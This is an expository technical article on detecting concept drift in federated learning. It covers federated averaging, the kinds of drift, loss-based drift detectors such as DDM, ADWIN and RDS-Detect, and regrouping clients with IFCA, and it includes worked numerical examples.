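# Detecting concept drift during federated training and regrouping clients as their data changes

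## Federated training and the ways client data changes

Federated learning trains a machine-learning model on data held by many clients, such as phones, cars, hospitals, or mobile network sites, without the clients sharing that data. Each client trains the model on its own data, and a central server combines the results. Standard methods assume that the character of a client's data stays the same throughout training, but in practice it often changes. For example, people pick up new slang, a car leaves the city for the country, or a hospital revises how it diagnoses a disease. To keep working, a system has to detect these changes, group the affected clients with others whose data now resembles theirs, and retrain the models those groups share.

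### Federated averaging

Most methods in the field build on federated averaging. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced it with mobile phones in mind. It proceeds in rounds, and each round has the same steps:

1. The server picks a random fraction of the clients and sends each of them the current model, which is a list of numbers w, the weights.
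2. Each picked client k goes through its own n_k examples, usually several times and in small batches. After each batch it shifts the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss, the measure of how wrong the model's predictions are. It ends with its own version of the weights, w_k.
3. The clients send their versions back, and the server averages them in proportion to the amount of data behind each:

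w_new = Σ_k (n_k / n) · w_k, where n is the number of examples at all the clients that took part.

Suppose two clients train a model with a single weight. Client A has 300 examples, and the weight that fits them best is 2. Client B has 100 examples, and the weight that fits them best is 6. Each client's loss is half the squared distance from its best weight, and each round of local training moves the weight halfway to that best value. The server starts at w = 0. Client A moves to 1 and client B to 3, and the server averages the results in proportion to the number of examples, which gives 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 3 = 1.5. In the next round A moves to 1.75 and B to 3.75, and the average is 2.25. Further rounds approach 3, the weight with the lowest average loss over all 400 examples. This weight suits neither client exactly, and it is nearer to A's best weight because A has more data.

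Averaging the weights of two neural networks could in principle produce a model much worse than either. McMahan and colleagues tested this with two digit recognisers, each trained on 600 images. The averaged model was bad when the two had started from different random weights, but when they had started from the same weights, it had a lower loss on the full training set than either of them. This is why the first step is to send every client the same model. Letting clients do a lot of local work between averages reduced the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100, compared with sending a gradient after every step.

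In these experiments each client's dataset was fixed. McMahan and colleagues listed client data that changes over time among the practical problems of a deployed system but did not address it. If training simply continues, a change in one client's data can raise the loss of another client that shares the model. In the two-client example, suppose B's data changes so that its best weight is now −6. The shared weight moves from 3 to 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × (−6) = 0, and A's loss rises from 0.5 to 2, although A's data has not changed.

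### What can change at a client

Write P_c(x, y; t) for the joint distribution from which client c draws inputs x and labels y at time step t: how often each input turns up, and with which label. One such distribution is a concept. A time step is the interval at which new data may arrive, and it usually contains many rounds. Jothimurugesan, Hsieh and colleagues (2023), in *Federated Learning under Distributed Concept Drift*, ran 100 rounds per time step in their experiments on artificial drifts and 10 on satellite images. By their definition client c drifts at time t if

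P_c(x, y; t) ≠ P_c(x, y; t−1).

Differences between clients at the same moment are usually called heterogeneity. *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Task-Free Federated Continual Forecasting via Two-Tier Replay* (2026) distinguishes this from drift, which it defines as change over time at a single client. Either can occur without the other. For example, ten hospitals with different but stable patient populations are heterogeneous without drifting, while ten identical hospitals that adopt a new diagnostic rule on the same day drift but remain identical.

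The joint distribution can be factored as P(x) · P(y given x) or as P(y) · P(x given y), and the kinds of drift correspond to the factor that changes. *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation* (Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues, 2013) has an example that illustrates all of them. A classifier sorts property news for a reader who is looking for a flat, so articles on dwellings are relevant and articles on holiday homes are not. Real drift is a change in P(y given x), and it occurs if the reader buys a flat and starts looking for a holiday home, because the same article now deserves the opposite label. Covariate shift is a change in P(x) while P(y given x) stays the same. It occurs if a new editor changes how the articles are written but the reader's interests stay the same, so the right label for any given article does not change. Label shift is a change in P(y) while P(x given y) stays the same,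 as when a crisis brings many articles on dwellings and few on holiday homes, but each kind is written as before.

The kinds of drift can overlap. Suppose 90% of flu patients and 10% of cold patients have a certain symptom. When flu and colds are equally common, a patient with the symptom has flu with probability 0.9. If flu falls to one case in ten, the probability drops to 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.09) = 0.5, and if flu becomes rarer still, the best guess switches to a cold. This is label shift because the symptoms of each illness have stayed the same, but P(y given x) has changed too. *FedDAA* (Peng and Tang, 2025) assumes that label shift doesn't move the decision boundary, the surface that separates the classes. That is a fair approximation when the classes hardly overlap, as with clear images of digits, but a poor one when many inputs are ambiguous.

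Even specialists classify cases of drift differently. Khan and Sadaoui (2026), in *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection*, use credit-card fraud as an example of two kinds of drift occurring at once. They classify customers' holiday spending as real drift and fraudsters' new tactics as a change in the inputs. The reverse seems at least as defensible, because a new tactic means that purchases that used to be innocent are now signs of fraud.

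The vocabulary adds to the trouble. *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* (2022) fills two tables with synonyms, and a reader of the federated literature will meet at least these:

| Kind | What changes | Other names |
|---|---|---|
| Real drift | P(y given x) | concept shift, conditional change, actual drift |
| Covariate shift | P(x), with P(y given x) fixed | virtual drift, feature change, sampling shift, feature distribution skew |
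| Label shift | P(y), with P(x given y) fixed | label drift, target shift, prior probability shift, label distribution skew |

"Concept drift" is the least consistently used term. Jothimurugesan and colleagues use it for any change over time in P(x, y). So do Gama and colleagues, who call a change in P(y given x) "real concept drift". Peng and Tang also apply the term to differences between clients at a single moment, which Li, Fenoglio and colleagues (2026), in *Federated Learning with Profile Mapping under Distribution Shifts and Drifts*, call "distribution shift". Li, Avdiukhin and colleagues (2026), in *Fielding*, use "concept drift" only for a changed relation between inputs and labels, and "data drift" as the umbrella term. The reference survey *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) uses "concept drift" when the same label goes with different inputs for different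 clients, as when parked cars are covered in snow in one part of a country but not in another. A claim that a method handles concept drift is therefore hard to interpret without checking which meaning its designers intended.

Karimireddy, Kale and colleagues (2019), in *SCAFFOLD*, use "client drift" to mean that local models move apart during local training, and the term usually has nothing to do with changing data. For example, two clients, A and B, might have equal amounts of data and best weights of 2 and 6, with B's loss three times as steep as A's. The best shared weight is then 5, but if both clients train to their own optimum before reporting, the server averages 2 and 6 and gets 4. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that the effect persists even when every client takes part in every round and computes exact gradients. Shen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *FedEve*, add "period drift",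 which arises because the clients that take part in a round differ from the population as a whole.

This last effect can closely resemble real drift. *Applied Federated Learning* (2018), which describes training query suggestions for Google's keyboard, reports that phones trained only while charging, idle and on an unmetered connection, which mostly meant at night. The few that trained by day came from an unusual part of the user population, so the average loss rose every day and fell every night. A monitor that tracked only this average would have reported drift each morning, even if no user's typing had changed.

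### When the change comes

For a single client, Gama and colleagues distinguish drifts by how the new concept replaces the old. Drift is sudden when, for example, a sensor in a chemical plant is replaced with one of different calibration. It is incremental when the data passes through many intermediate concepts, as when a sensor wears out. In gradual drift, the two concepts alternate for a while, as when a reader of property news becomes interested in holiday homes but still sometimes reads about dwellings. The data is then a mixture (1 − a) · P_old + a · P_new, in which a rises from 0 to 1. In recurring drift, an old concept returns, as with fashions or seasonal illness. A one-off outlier is not drift and requires no adaptation.

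During gradual drift, a client has data from two concepts, so any scheme that puts each client in exactly one group will misplace some of that data. Recurring drift makes it worthwhile to keep a model that no client is currently using.

When there are many clients, drift can also vary in timing. It is simultaneous if it reaches all clients in the same time step, and staggered if it reaches them at different times. Jothimurugesan and colleagues give the example of a phone keyboard in the weeks when "war" became the likely word after "Ukraine". Each phone's data changed when its owner caught up with the news. Their basic test pattern has ten clients and ten time steps, and the clients move from one concept to a second between steps 4 and 8. A harder pattern has four concepts, with new ones appearing at different clients in the same time step and old ones sometimes returning. Whatever the timing,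 clients can all move to the same new concept, as in the keyboard example, or each to a different one.

A staggered drift looks gradual at the server even when each client's data changes suddenly. Once three in ten clients have switched, the pooled data is a 70:30 mixture of two concepts that no single client has. Jothimurugesan and colleagues found that methods that judge drift from quantities averaged over all clients did badly during this transition, because some clients were drifting and others were not.

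### Why one model can fail

If half the clients label the same inputs in exactly the opposite way to the other half, any single binary classifier will average 50% accuracy across the two halves. Each of its predictions is right for one half and wrong for the other, so if its accuracy is a on the first half, it is 1 − a on the second. A larger network or more data would not help, because the inputs contain no information about which half they came from.

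Exact reversal is the extreme case of a simple rule. Let d be the share of inputs on which two concepts disagree, and q the share of the data that follows the new one. Where the concepts agree, a single model can be right for everybody. Where they disagree it does best to side with the majority. So, with noiseless labels and the same inputs everywhere, its accuracy cannot exceed

1 − d · min(q, 1 − q).

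Average accuracy across clients can hide a model's complete failure on a few of them. If only a tenth of the clients have reversed labels, a single model can still average 90% while being wrong every time for that tenth.

The artificial datasets of Jothimurugesan and colleagues allow a rough check of the rule, because their definitions fix d. In SINE, the second concept reverses every label. In CIRCLE, the label depends on whether a point in a square lies inside a circle, and the drift replaces that circle with another that touches it from outside. If the points are spread evenly over the square, the two concepts give different labels to 27% of them. In the two-concept version of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the drift swaps the labels of the digits 1 and 2. In SEA, the label depends on whether two numbers add up to at most 9 before the drift, and at most 8 after it. The accuracies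 below are averages over clients and time steps, excluding steps at which a drift occurs. The oracle is an idealised method that knows each client's true concept and trains one model for each concept.

| Dataset | Inputs on which the concepts disagree | One model, no response to drift | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| SINE | 100% | 52.1% | 98.5% |
| CIRCLE | about 27% | 88.4% | 97.8% |
| MNIST, two concepts | about 20% | 87.4% | 95.5% |
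| SEA, two concepts | about 8.5% | 86.5% | 87.8% |

Separate models help more when the concepts disagree more. On SEA, where random errors in 10% of the labels limit every method to about 90% accuracy, the gain is barely larger than the variation between runs.

The reversal argument explains only part of the SINE result. The averages also cover time steps in which all clients share one concept, when a single model could do well. The single model in the table keeps training on all data since the start, including outdated data. A single model trained only on the newest time step scored 86.3% on SINE. By that comparison, stale data caused most of the accuracy loss, and the coexistence of two concepts accounts for roughly the 12 points that remain.

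The argument does not apply under pure covariate shift, where the right label for a given input is the same for every client. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* concludes that a single model may in principle be appropriate in this case. It also lists reasons to want a single model even in other cases, including that it can serve clients with no data of their own and that staff can check it by hand before release. However, a single model cannot fit decision boundaries that differ between clients, as *FedRC* (2023) also argues.

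### Many models and changing membership

The alternative is to train several models and let each client use the one that suits it. With a single model h, the aim is to minimise the expected loss ℓ summed over all clients and time steps:

Σ_t Σ_c E[ ℓ(h(x), y) ], with (x, y) drawn from P_c(x, y; t).

With M models h_1, …, h_M, and g(c, t) for the group of client c at time t, it becomes

Σ_t Σ_c E[ ℓ(h_g(c,t)(x), y) ].

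Each client's loss is measured only on its own group's model, and the group assignment g may change from one time step to the next. In the reversed-label case, using two models with the correct assignment raises the attainable accuracy from 50% to 100%. The system isn't given g, so it has to infer both g and the number of groups M while it trains the models. If there is only one group, the method reduces to training a single model for all clients. If every client has its own group, each trains only on its own data, which defeats the purpose of federation.

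In the version that Jothimurugesan and colleagues use, each time step's data from a client is assigned to a group, so the client can change groups over time. A client that receives 500 examples per step, and spends three steps under the old concept and two under the new, contributes 1,500 examples to the first model and 1,000 to the second. Each group trains its model by ordinary federated averaging, weighted by these counts. The client makes predictions with its current group's model. Their method, FedDrift, determines group membership by comparing losses.

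### Satellite images of Africa

Artificial drifts don't show whether similar changes happen in practice. The best-known real example in this literature comes from Functional Map of the World (FMoW), a collection of satellite images. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) describes the task as classifying images from five regions of the world and many years into 62 kinds of building or land use. Jothimurugesan and colleagues kept the ten most common classes and treated each region as a client. They used each year from 2010 to 2017 as a time step and combined the years from 2002 to 2009, which had few images, into one more.

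The mix of classes changes slowly worldwide but quickly in Africa, where the share of places of worship falls and the share of single-unit homes grows, with a marked jump in 2014. After that jump, a model trained on all regions together reaches 48% accuracy in Africa, compared with 66% in the rest of the world. A server that tracked only the global class mix would have detected little of this change.

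It is harder to say how much of the 18-point gap is due to drift, because the comparison is between two places, not between Africa before and after 2014. Africa is also short of data. *Accuracy on the Line* finds that it has the second smallest number of training images of any region and generally the worst accuracy. Scarcity cannot fully explain the low accuracy, since Oceania has even fewer images. *WILDS* (2020), the benchmark that supplied this version of the dataset, suggests that time also matters, because the difference between regions appeared there only when the test images also came from later years.

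Jothimurugesan and colleagues classify the change as label shift, so the reversed-label argument does not apply. A separate model can still help, for the same reason as with flu and colds. When an image could show either a small church or a house, the better guess depends on which is more common in that region at that time.

Researchers also choose what counts as a client. *Fielding*, by Li and colleagues, divides the same collection among 302 clients, one for each zone of a standard map grid. With only five clients, a building boom around one city can disappear in the average for Africa, much as Africa's change disappears in the average for the world.

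## Detecting drift at a client from a rise in its loss

Drift usually makes a client's model wrong more often, so most detectors watch for a rise in loss. FedDrift, the method of Jothimurugesan and colleagues, uses a very simple test. At each time step, every client does the following:

1. It receives new labelled examples and computes the current model's average loss on them, before any training on them.
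2. It subtracts the loss that it computed in the same way one time step earlier.
3. It reports drift if the difference exceeds a threshold δ.

Client c therefore reports drift at time step t if

ℓ_c(t) > ℓ_c(t−1) + δ.

Suppose a model gets 25 of 500 new examples wrong in one time step and 60 of 500 in the next. Its error rate has risen from 5% to 12%, which is more than a threshold of δ = 0.04 allows, so the client reports drift. The client has to score the model before training it on the new examples, because a model that has already fitted them makes few mistakes on them even if they follow a new concept. Scoring also requires labels, so the test can't run until they arrive. When FedDrift has several models, the client compares the lowest loss any of them achieves in one time step with the lowest in the next.

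The test can only detect changes that make the model less accurate, and it needs enough examples in each time step to measure the difference. Jothimurugesan and colleagues state both assumptions, call the test basic, and recommend one with firmer statistical grounds for production use.

### Choosing the threshold

Even without drift, the measured error rate varies, because each batch of new data is a random sample. If the true error rate is p and each batch has n examples, the difference between two measured error rates has a standard error of

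√(2p(1 − p) / n).

At 5% error and 500 examples, the standard error is about 0.014. A threshold of 0.04 is then 2.9 standard errors, so chance alone produces a larger rise in roughly 0.2% of tests. With 50 examples, the same threshold gives a false alarm in roughly 18% of tests.

| Examples per time step | Standard error of the difference | False alarms at δ = 0.04 | δ that keeps false alarms near 0.2% |
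|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.044 | 18% | 0.13 |
| 200 | 0.022 | 3% | 0.06 |
| 500 | 0.014 | 0.2% | 0.04 |
| 2,000 | 0.007 | almost none | 0.02 |

These figures use the normal approximation, which is rough for small batches. With 50 examples, a rise of more than 0.04 means at least three more errors than before, and the exact probability of that is about 12%.

More tests also produce more false alarms. Ten clients over ten time steps make 90 comparisons. With 500 examples each, a false alarm would occur in about one run in six, but with 50 there would be more than ten in every run.

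Jothimurugesan and colleagues tried ten values of the threshold δ from 0.02 to 0.20 and reported each method's accuracy at its best threshold for each dataset. Fixing δ at 0.04 changed FedDrift's accuracy by at most one percentage point, which suggests that the exact value is not critical. However, every client in their artificial datasets received 500 examples per time step. If some clients receive 50 examples and others 2,000, a common threshold will be too low for the clients with 50 and needlessly high for those with 2,000. Each client can easily calculate its own δ from its error rate and batch size.

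The formula applies to error rates. With cross-entropy loss, which also depends on the model's confidence, δ is on a different scale and the client has to estimate the variance from its own examples. Jothimurugesan and colleagues suggest that testing for a proportional rise in loss may work better than testing for an absolute one when models' usual losses differ.

### A drift that the test misses

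In the SEA dataset, a real drift can stay below the detection threshold. The labels depend on whether the sum of two inputs, x1 and x2, is at most θ, and 10% of the labels are flipped. Both inputs are uniform between 0 and 10, so for θ up to 10 the share of points with x1 + x2 ≤ θ is θ²/200. Moving θ from 9 to 9.5 therefore relabels (90.25 − 81)/200, or 4.6%, of the points.

Suppose the model has learned the old boundary perfectly. On the relabelled points, its error rate rises from 10% to 90%, because only the flipped labels now agree with its predictions. The overall error rises by 0.8 × 0.046 = 0.037, which is below δ = 0.04. The larger move from 9 to 8, which relabels 8.5% of the points, raises the error by 0.068.

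Neither outcome is certain because of sampling noise. With 500 examples per time step, the client would report the smaller drift about 44% of the time and the larger one about 90% of the time. The flipped labels shrink the rise by a fifth. They also raise the normal error rate to 10%, which increases the false-alarm rate from 0.2% to nearly 2%. To detect the smaller drift 90% of the time with 1% false alarms, a client would need about 1,800 labelled examples per time step and a threshold of 0.023.

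A missed drift is unlikely to be caught later. At the next time step, both losses are measured after the change, so the expected rise is zero or less. Meanwhile, the client trains its group's model on data from the new concept. The same weakness affects the detection of incremental drift. If θ moves from 9 to 8.5, then to 8 and then to 7.5, the error of a model that did not adapt would rise by about 0.1 overall, but by no more than 0.035 at any single step.

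Progress in training can also hide a drift. If training has reduced the error on the old concept from 15% to 10% since the last test, a drift that adds 5 percentage points leaves the measured error unchanged. This is most likely early in training, when the model is improving quickly. Jothimurugesan and colleagues show one run on the four-concept version of MNIST in which six clients drifted at the third time step. Five reported the drift, and the sixth stayed with the old model.

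### Detectors with a longer memory

The classical detectors, which researchers designed for a single stream of data, compare the present with more than one earlier step.

Gama, Medas and colleagues introduced the drift detection method (DDM) in *Learning with Drift Detection*. DDM tracks the error rate p_i over the first i examples and its standard deviation s_i = √(p_i(1 − p_i)/i). It stores p_min and s_min, the values of p_i and s_i when their sum was lowest. DDM gives a warning when p_i + s_i reaches p_min + 2·s_min and declares drift at p_min + 3·s_min. The learner then trains a new model on the examples since the warning. If the error falls again after a warning, DDM treats the warning as a false alarm.

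Suppose a model has had a 5% error rate over 500 examples and drift then raises the rate to 15%. On average, DDM warns after about 50 more examples and declares drift after about 120. If the drift comes after 5,000 examples instead, DDM takes about 320 to declare it, because new errors have less effect on a longer average. DDM has an advantage over the one-step test during training because p_min falls as the model improves, so the comparison is always with the model's best period.

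In experiments by Gama and colleagues, a neural network ended with 49% error without DDM and 2% with it after the labels were reversed. On data defined by four successive circles, which they classify as gradual drift, DDM reduced the network's error only from 23.3% to 22.5%. On electricity prices from New South Wales, a decision tree had 18.7% error on the last day when trained on all earlier data, and 10.4% when DDM chose the training period. The best training period they found with hindsight also gave 10.4%.

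The Page-Hinkley test keeps a running sum of small rises in the loss. At each step it subtracts the running mean and a small tolerance from the new loss, then adds the result to the sum. It fires when the sum exceeds its lowest point by more than a set amount λ. If the loss stays 0.03 above the mean, with a tolerance of 0.01 and λ = 0.1, the sum grows by 0.02 per step and the test fires at the sixth step. It can take longer in practice because the mean also rises gradually. The test derives from CUSUM, the cumulative-sum method, which works in much the same way but uses a fixed reference level.

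ADWIN (adaptive windowing) keeps a window of recent losses and tries many ways of splitting it into an older and a newer part. If the means of the two parts differ by more than chance would plausibly explain, it drops the older part. The difference it requires shrinks as both parts grow, so the user does not have to choose a window length. While the true mean is constant, the probability that ADWIN shortens the window at any given step stays below a limit that the user sets. To maintain this guarantee, ADWIN needs many values to confirm a small change, so it is better suited to a client that records a loss for each example than to one that records a single average loss per time step.

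Dalle Lucca Tosi and Theobald (2023) report that current detectors of this kind miss few drifts but still tend to raise many false alarms. DDM's design suggests one reason. DDM repeats its comparison after every example, always against the model's best past performance, so chance variation can cross even a threshold of three standard deviations.

### Testing at the server or at the client

A server could run any of these detectors on the average loss of all its clients. This works well when the clients drift at the same time, because averaging removes much of the sampling noise. With ten clients at 5% error and 500 examples each, a threshold of 0.013 at the server gives the same 0.2% false-alarm rate as a threshold of 0.04 at a single client. If a drift adds 0.02 to every client's error, the server detects it about 94% of the time, while a single client detects it only 9% of the time.

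The result reverses when clients drift at different times. Suppose drift reaches one new client per time step and raises that client's error by 0.1. The client's own test detects the rise more than 99% of the time. The average error over all ten clients rises by only 0.01, which the server detects in about 28% of cases, even with its lower threshold. The server's alarm also doesn't show which client has drifted.

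Jothimurugesan and colleagues ran DriftSurf, a detector-based method for centralised data, at the server. It reached 84.2% accuracy on SINE and 92.3% on CIRCLE. The single model trained only on the newest time step did slightly better, at 86.3% and 93.7%, and FedDrift reached 97.4% and 97.8%. Most of FedDrift's lead may come from using several models rather than from where it runs the test. Comparing DriftSurf with the model trained only on the newest time step is more informative, since both methods train a single model. On the two-concept MNIST, however, DriftSurf was ahead of that model by about one percentage point.

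*Asynchronous Federated Learning for Sensor Data with Concept Drift* (Chen, Chai and colleagues, 2021) presents FedConD, a method for devices that report to the server at different times. It also tests for drift locally. A device downloads the server's model, scores it on newly arrived data and compares the score with the mean of up to 20 earlier scores. If the difference is significant at the 5% level, the device reports drift and then trains with a stronger pull towards the server's model. Comparing with this mean rather than only the previous score reduces the standard error of the difference by about a quarter. But the mean also includes scores from when the model was worse. If accuracy has risen steadily from 70% to 90%, the mean is about 80%, so a sudden fall from 90% to 79% is hard to detect.

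Anyone who implements FedConD should check its formula. With s̄ for the mean of the a earlier scores, s_new for the new score and ŝ for the mean of them all, the test statistic is

(|s̄ − s_new| − 0.5Δ) / √(ŝ(1 − ŝ)Δ), with Δ = 1/a + 1.

This formula counts each score as one observation, however many examples it is based on. With 20 earlier scores averaging 95% accuracy, even a fall to zero would give a p-value of about 0.08, which is too high to raise an alarm. The standard test for comparing two proportions counts examples instead. With 500 examples per score, Δ becomes 1/10,000 + 1/500, and a fall of about 1.8 percentage points is enough to raise an alarm. Chen and colleagues report that FedConD does detect drift in their experiments, so their code presumably differs from the printed formula. The formula also uses an absolute value, so a sudden improvement looks like drift unless the device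 checks the direction of the change.

In federated training, a client's loss can also rise because another client's drift has shifted the shared model, as in the earlier two-client example. A local test then reports drift even though the client's own data has not changed. The client can separate the two causes by keeping some older labelled examples and scoring the same model on old and new data. If the loss is high on both, the model has probably changed, whereas a high loss only on the new data means the client's data has probably changed.

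Clients can test for drift locally with little computation. Forsman and Jakobson (2026), in *Detection and Adaptation of Staggered Concept Drift in Federated Online Learning*, designed a system for trucks with weak processors and tested it on Raspberry Pi computers. Each client runs a lightweight detector such as DDM on its own prediction errors, and the server re-evaluates the groups only after an alarm, whereas FedDrift has every client score every model at every time step. Forsman and Jakobson count a second alarm during the same drift as a false positive, which makes sense if every alarm triggers retraining.

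In *Detect, adapt, overcome*, Rahman, Manikku Badu and colleagues (2025) use local loss to sort clients by type of drift and respond to each type differently. They report that drifted clients converged faster than with the baseline method, and that the global model stayed stable even under extreme drift. Loss over time can plausibly separate a sudden drift from a slow one, but it is a weaker guide to whether P(y given x) or only P(x) has changed. An error rate that rises from 5% to 12% may mean that the labelling rule has changed, or that more of the inputs are of a kind the model always handled poorly.

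### Comparing the distribution of client losses

A server that receives each client's loss can do more than average them. Jagtani, Ropinski and Kasneci, in *Explainable Federated Learning*, propose RDS-Detect, which looks at how the losses are distributed. In every round each client sends the shared model's loss on its local test set. The server pools the losses from the last w rounds as a reference and calculates the relative drift score:

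RDS = W(reference, current) / standard deviation of the reference.

W is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance by which one set of values has to move to match the other. Both parts of the formula give more weight to clients with more data. Suppose four equally weighted clients had losses of 0.15, 0.18, 0.22 and 0.25 in each earlier round and now have 0.05, 0.08, 0.32 and 0.35. The average is still 0.20, but each value has moved by 0.10. The earlier losses have a standard deviation of 0.038, so the score is 0.10 / 0.038, or about 2.6.

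The server first records the score during a calibration period, when it raises no alarms, and computes the score's mean μ and standard deviation σ. It then sets the threshold at μ + kσ, choosing k so that the probability of any false alarm over all of monitoring should be at most 5%. For 150 rounds of monitoring, k is about 3.4. To reduce false alarms further, the server raises an alarm only after several high scores in a row, and such a run can begin only in a round when the average loss has risen. The server keeps the reference fixed during a run so that the new losses do not become part of it.

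The rule about the average loss limits what the method can detect. In the example with four clients, the distribution has changed sharply but the average has not risen, so no run could begin. Drifts that help some clients as much as they hurt others are the clearest reason to look beyond the average, but RDS-Detect could not respond to one until the average happened to rise.

Jagtani and colleagues tested the method on six datasets: the artificial Agrawal and Hyperplane streams, and real data on wine quality, diabetes, heart disease and credit risk. They ran each dataset five times, with 4 to 10 clients and 200 or 300 rounds. They introduced the drifts themselves, either by changing the rule behind the labels or, in the four real datasets, by adding noise to one feature. Four of the six drifts were sudden and two were gradual. The table gives the average F1 score, which combines the share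 of alarms that were correct with the share of drifts detected and is 1 for a perfect detector. The delay covers only drifts that the method detected.

| Method | Average F1 | Average delay in rounds |
|---|---|---|
| RDS-Detect | 0.97 | 1.9 |
| CUSUM | 0.78 | 3.0 |
| Page-Hinkley | 0.57 | 3.2 |
| ADWIN | 0.28 | 11.5 |
| KSWIN, which compares two windows of values | 0.14 | 10.0 |

RDS-Detect was weakest on the credit data, with an F1 of 0.80 and a delay of 5.8 rounds. The methods it was compared with all received only the average loss, one value per round. This especially disadvantages ADWIN, which has only ten new values ten rounds after a drift. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a server should use the individual losses. It doesn't show that RDS-Detect is better than a test at each client, because Jagtani and colleagues did not include one. The pooled score also doesn't identify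 which clients have drifted, and a system needs that information to regroup them.

### Does the false-alarm guarantee hold during training?

The proof of the 5% limit assumes that, without drift, the score follows a normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation in every round. Training breaks this assumption because an improving model has lower losses than in recent rounds, and the Wasserstein distance grows whether losses fall or rise.

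Suppose the reference covers five rounds and the clients' losses have a standard deviation of 0.05. If every loss falls by 0.002 per round, the current losses are on average 0.006 below the reference, and the score is about 0.12. If they fall by 0.01 per round, the score is about 0.58. With σ = 0.05 and k = 3.4, calibration during the slow phase gives a threshold of 0.29. If learning later speeds up, for example after a change in the learning rate, the score would exceed the threshold without any drift.

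Requiring the average loss to have risen prevents most of these alarms, but the proof does not cover this rule. The rule can also fail if the average rises briefly by chance. The rise starts a run, the server freezes the reference, and later improvement then moves the losses further from that reference.

More often the loss falls quickly at first and slowly later. Calibration during the fast phase gives a threshold of 0.75, and the score then drops to 0.12 or less. In typical training, the limit therefore probably holds and false alarms are very rare, but the server responds only to drifts that move the losses by at least three quarters of a standard deviation. It is safer to calibrate after the loss has levelled off, and to recalibrate after any change to the training schedule.

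Even when the loss is stable, a short calibration period makes false alarms more likely. If the server estimates μ and σ from 20 independent rounds, an extreme score is about five times as likely as the normal formula predicts. The upper limit on the chance of a false alarm over 150 rounds would then be about 27%, not 5%, without counting any reduction from requiring several high scores in a row.

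### Finding the feature that drifted

After an alarm, RDS-Detect uses SAGE to look for the features responsible. SAGE divides a model's reduction in loss among its input features. It hides some features by replacing their values with values from other examples, then measures the loss with the remaining features. A feature's SAGE value is how much the loss falls when that feature is revealed, averaged over every order in which the features could be revealed.

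For example, a model uses salary and age to predict whether a customer will repay a loan. Its loss is 0.70 with both features hidden, 0.50 with only salary, 0.60 with only age, and 0.30 with both. Salary reduces the loss by 0.20 if it is added first and by 0.30 if it is added second, so its value is the average, 0.25. The value for age, calculated the same way, is 0.15. The two values add up to the full reduction of 0.40.

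In the federated version, each client calculates these values on its own data, and the server averages them, weighting each client by how much data it has. The averages still add up to the overall reduction in loss, but they can differ from what SAGE would give on the pooled data because each client fills in hidden features from its own examples. When Jagtani and colleagues split the data evenly among clients, the rank correlation between the federated and pooled values was above 0.9 on the credit, heart disease and Hyperplane data, but only about 0.5 on the wine data.

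Averaging hides opposite changes here as well. In one Hyperplane experiment, a feature became more important for some clients after round 20 and less important for others, while its average SAGE value hardly moved. RDS-Detect therefore applies its drift score to the clients' individual SAGE values and ranks the features by the result. Jagtani and colleagues measured ranking quality as the average of 1/rank for the feature that had actually drifted, so 1 means that feature always came first. The drift score achieved 0.66. Comparing each feature's average SAGE value before and after the drift achieved 0.81, probably because averaging removes noise from the individual estimates. On the credit data, this simpler ranking scored only 0.33, equivalent to always ranking the drifted feature third.

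SAGE requires many evaluations of the model, so clients calculate it only after a suspected drift. Each client therefore has to store the models and data samples from the last w rounds, which is a considerable burden for a phone if the model is large.

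## Regrouping clients by comparing losses

A client that has detected drift needs a model that suits its new data. Another group may already have one, or the client may be the first to encounter the new concept. The existing models' losses on the new data help to tell which is true. If one of the models has a low loss, the client can join that model's group. If they all have a high loss, the system needs a new group. Methods for handling drift build on earlier work on grouping clients whose data differs but doesn't change over time.

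### Choosing the model with the lowest loss

Ghosh, Yin and colleagues (2020), in *An Efficient Framework for Clustered Federated Learning*, introduced the iterative federated clustering algorithm (IFCA). The user fixes the number of groups, k, in advance, and the server starts with k different models. Each round then has four steps:

1. The server sends all k models to the clients taking part.
2. Each client computes every model's loss on its own data and picks the model with the lowest.
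3. The client trains that model locally and returns it, along with the number of the group it picked.
4. The server averages the returned models separately for each group.

Ghosh and colleagues tested IFCA on handwritten digits rotated by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees, with one rotation per client. With 1,200 clients and 200 images each, IFCA reached 95.3% accuracy, compared with 89.7% for a single shared model and 80.1% for models that each client trained alone. With 4,800 clients and 50 images each, the figures were 94.2%, 86.7% and 63.3%. IFCA's lead over both alternatives was larger when each client had less data.

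IFCA's result depends on where the models start. For linear regression, Ghosh and colleagues prove that IFCA converges quickly if each model's starting distance from its group's best weights is less than a quarter of the smallest distance between two groups' best weights. In the earlier two-client example, A's best weight is 2 and B's is 6, so one model would have to start between 1 and 3 and the other between 5 and 7. If they start at 0 and −5 instead, both clients have a lower loss on the first model, so both pick it, and it moves towards 3 as a single shared model would. Neither client ever picks the second model, so it gets no training.

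*The Dynamics of Collapse and Recovery in Clustered Federated Learning* (2026) calls such a start a common preference and identifies a range of starting points from which the second model goes unused. In its simulations, this collapse could last for all 200 rounds. The usual remedy is to try several random starts. In the regression experiments of Ghosh and colleagues, a trial counted as a success if at least one of ten starts worked. *Communication-Efficient Clustered Federated Learning in Non-IID Wireless Networks* (2026) avoids a purely random initial grouping by having the server group the clients by a matrix of similarities between them before creating one model per group.

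Choosing the wrong number of groups, k, also makes IFCA less accurate. *Your Data, My Model* (2024) compared IFCA with a method that doesn't need to know the number of groups, using artificial regression data. With k set to 2, the two methods had similar errors when there were two true groups, but IFCA did much worse when there were five. IFCA can also do poorly with the right k. *Client-Conditional Federated Learning via Local Training Data Statistics* (2026) always gave IFCA the true number of groups and a single random start. IFCA recovered clearly distinct groups perfectly, but in an experiment that combined several kinds of difference between clients, its groups matched the true ones no better than chance.

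Drift can make IFCA group clients badly even after a good start. Suppose the two models have reached 2 and 6, and B's data then changes so that its best weight is −6. Both models now fit B badly, but B's loss is 32 with the model at 2 and 72 with the model at 6, so B joins A. If the server weights clients by how much data they have, the shared model moves from 2 to 0, and A's loss rises from 0 to 2. B could have the model at 6 to itself, but IFCA compares the models only with one another, so a client joins the one with the lowest loss, however high that loss is.

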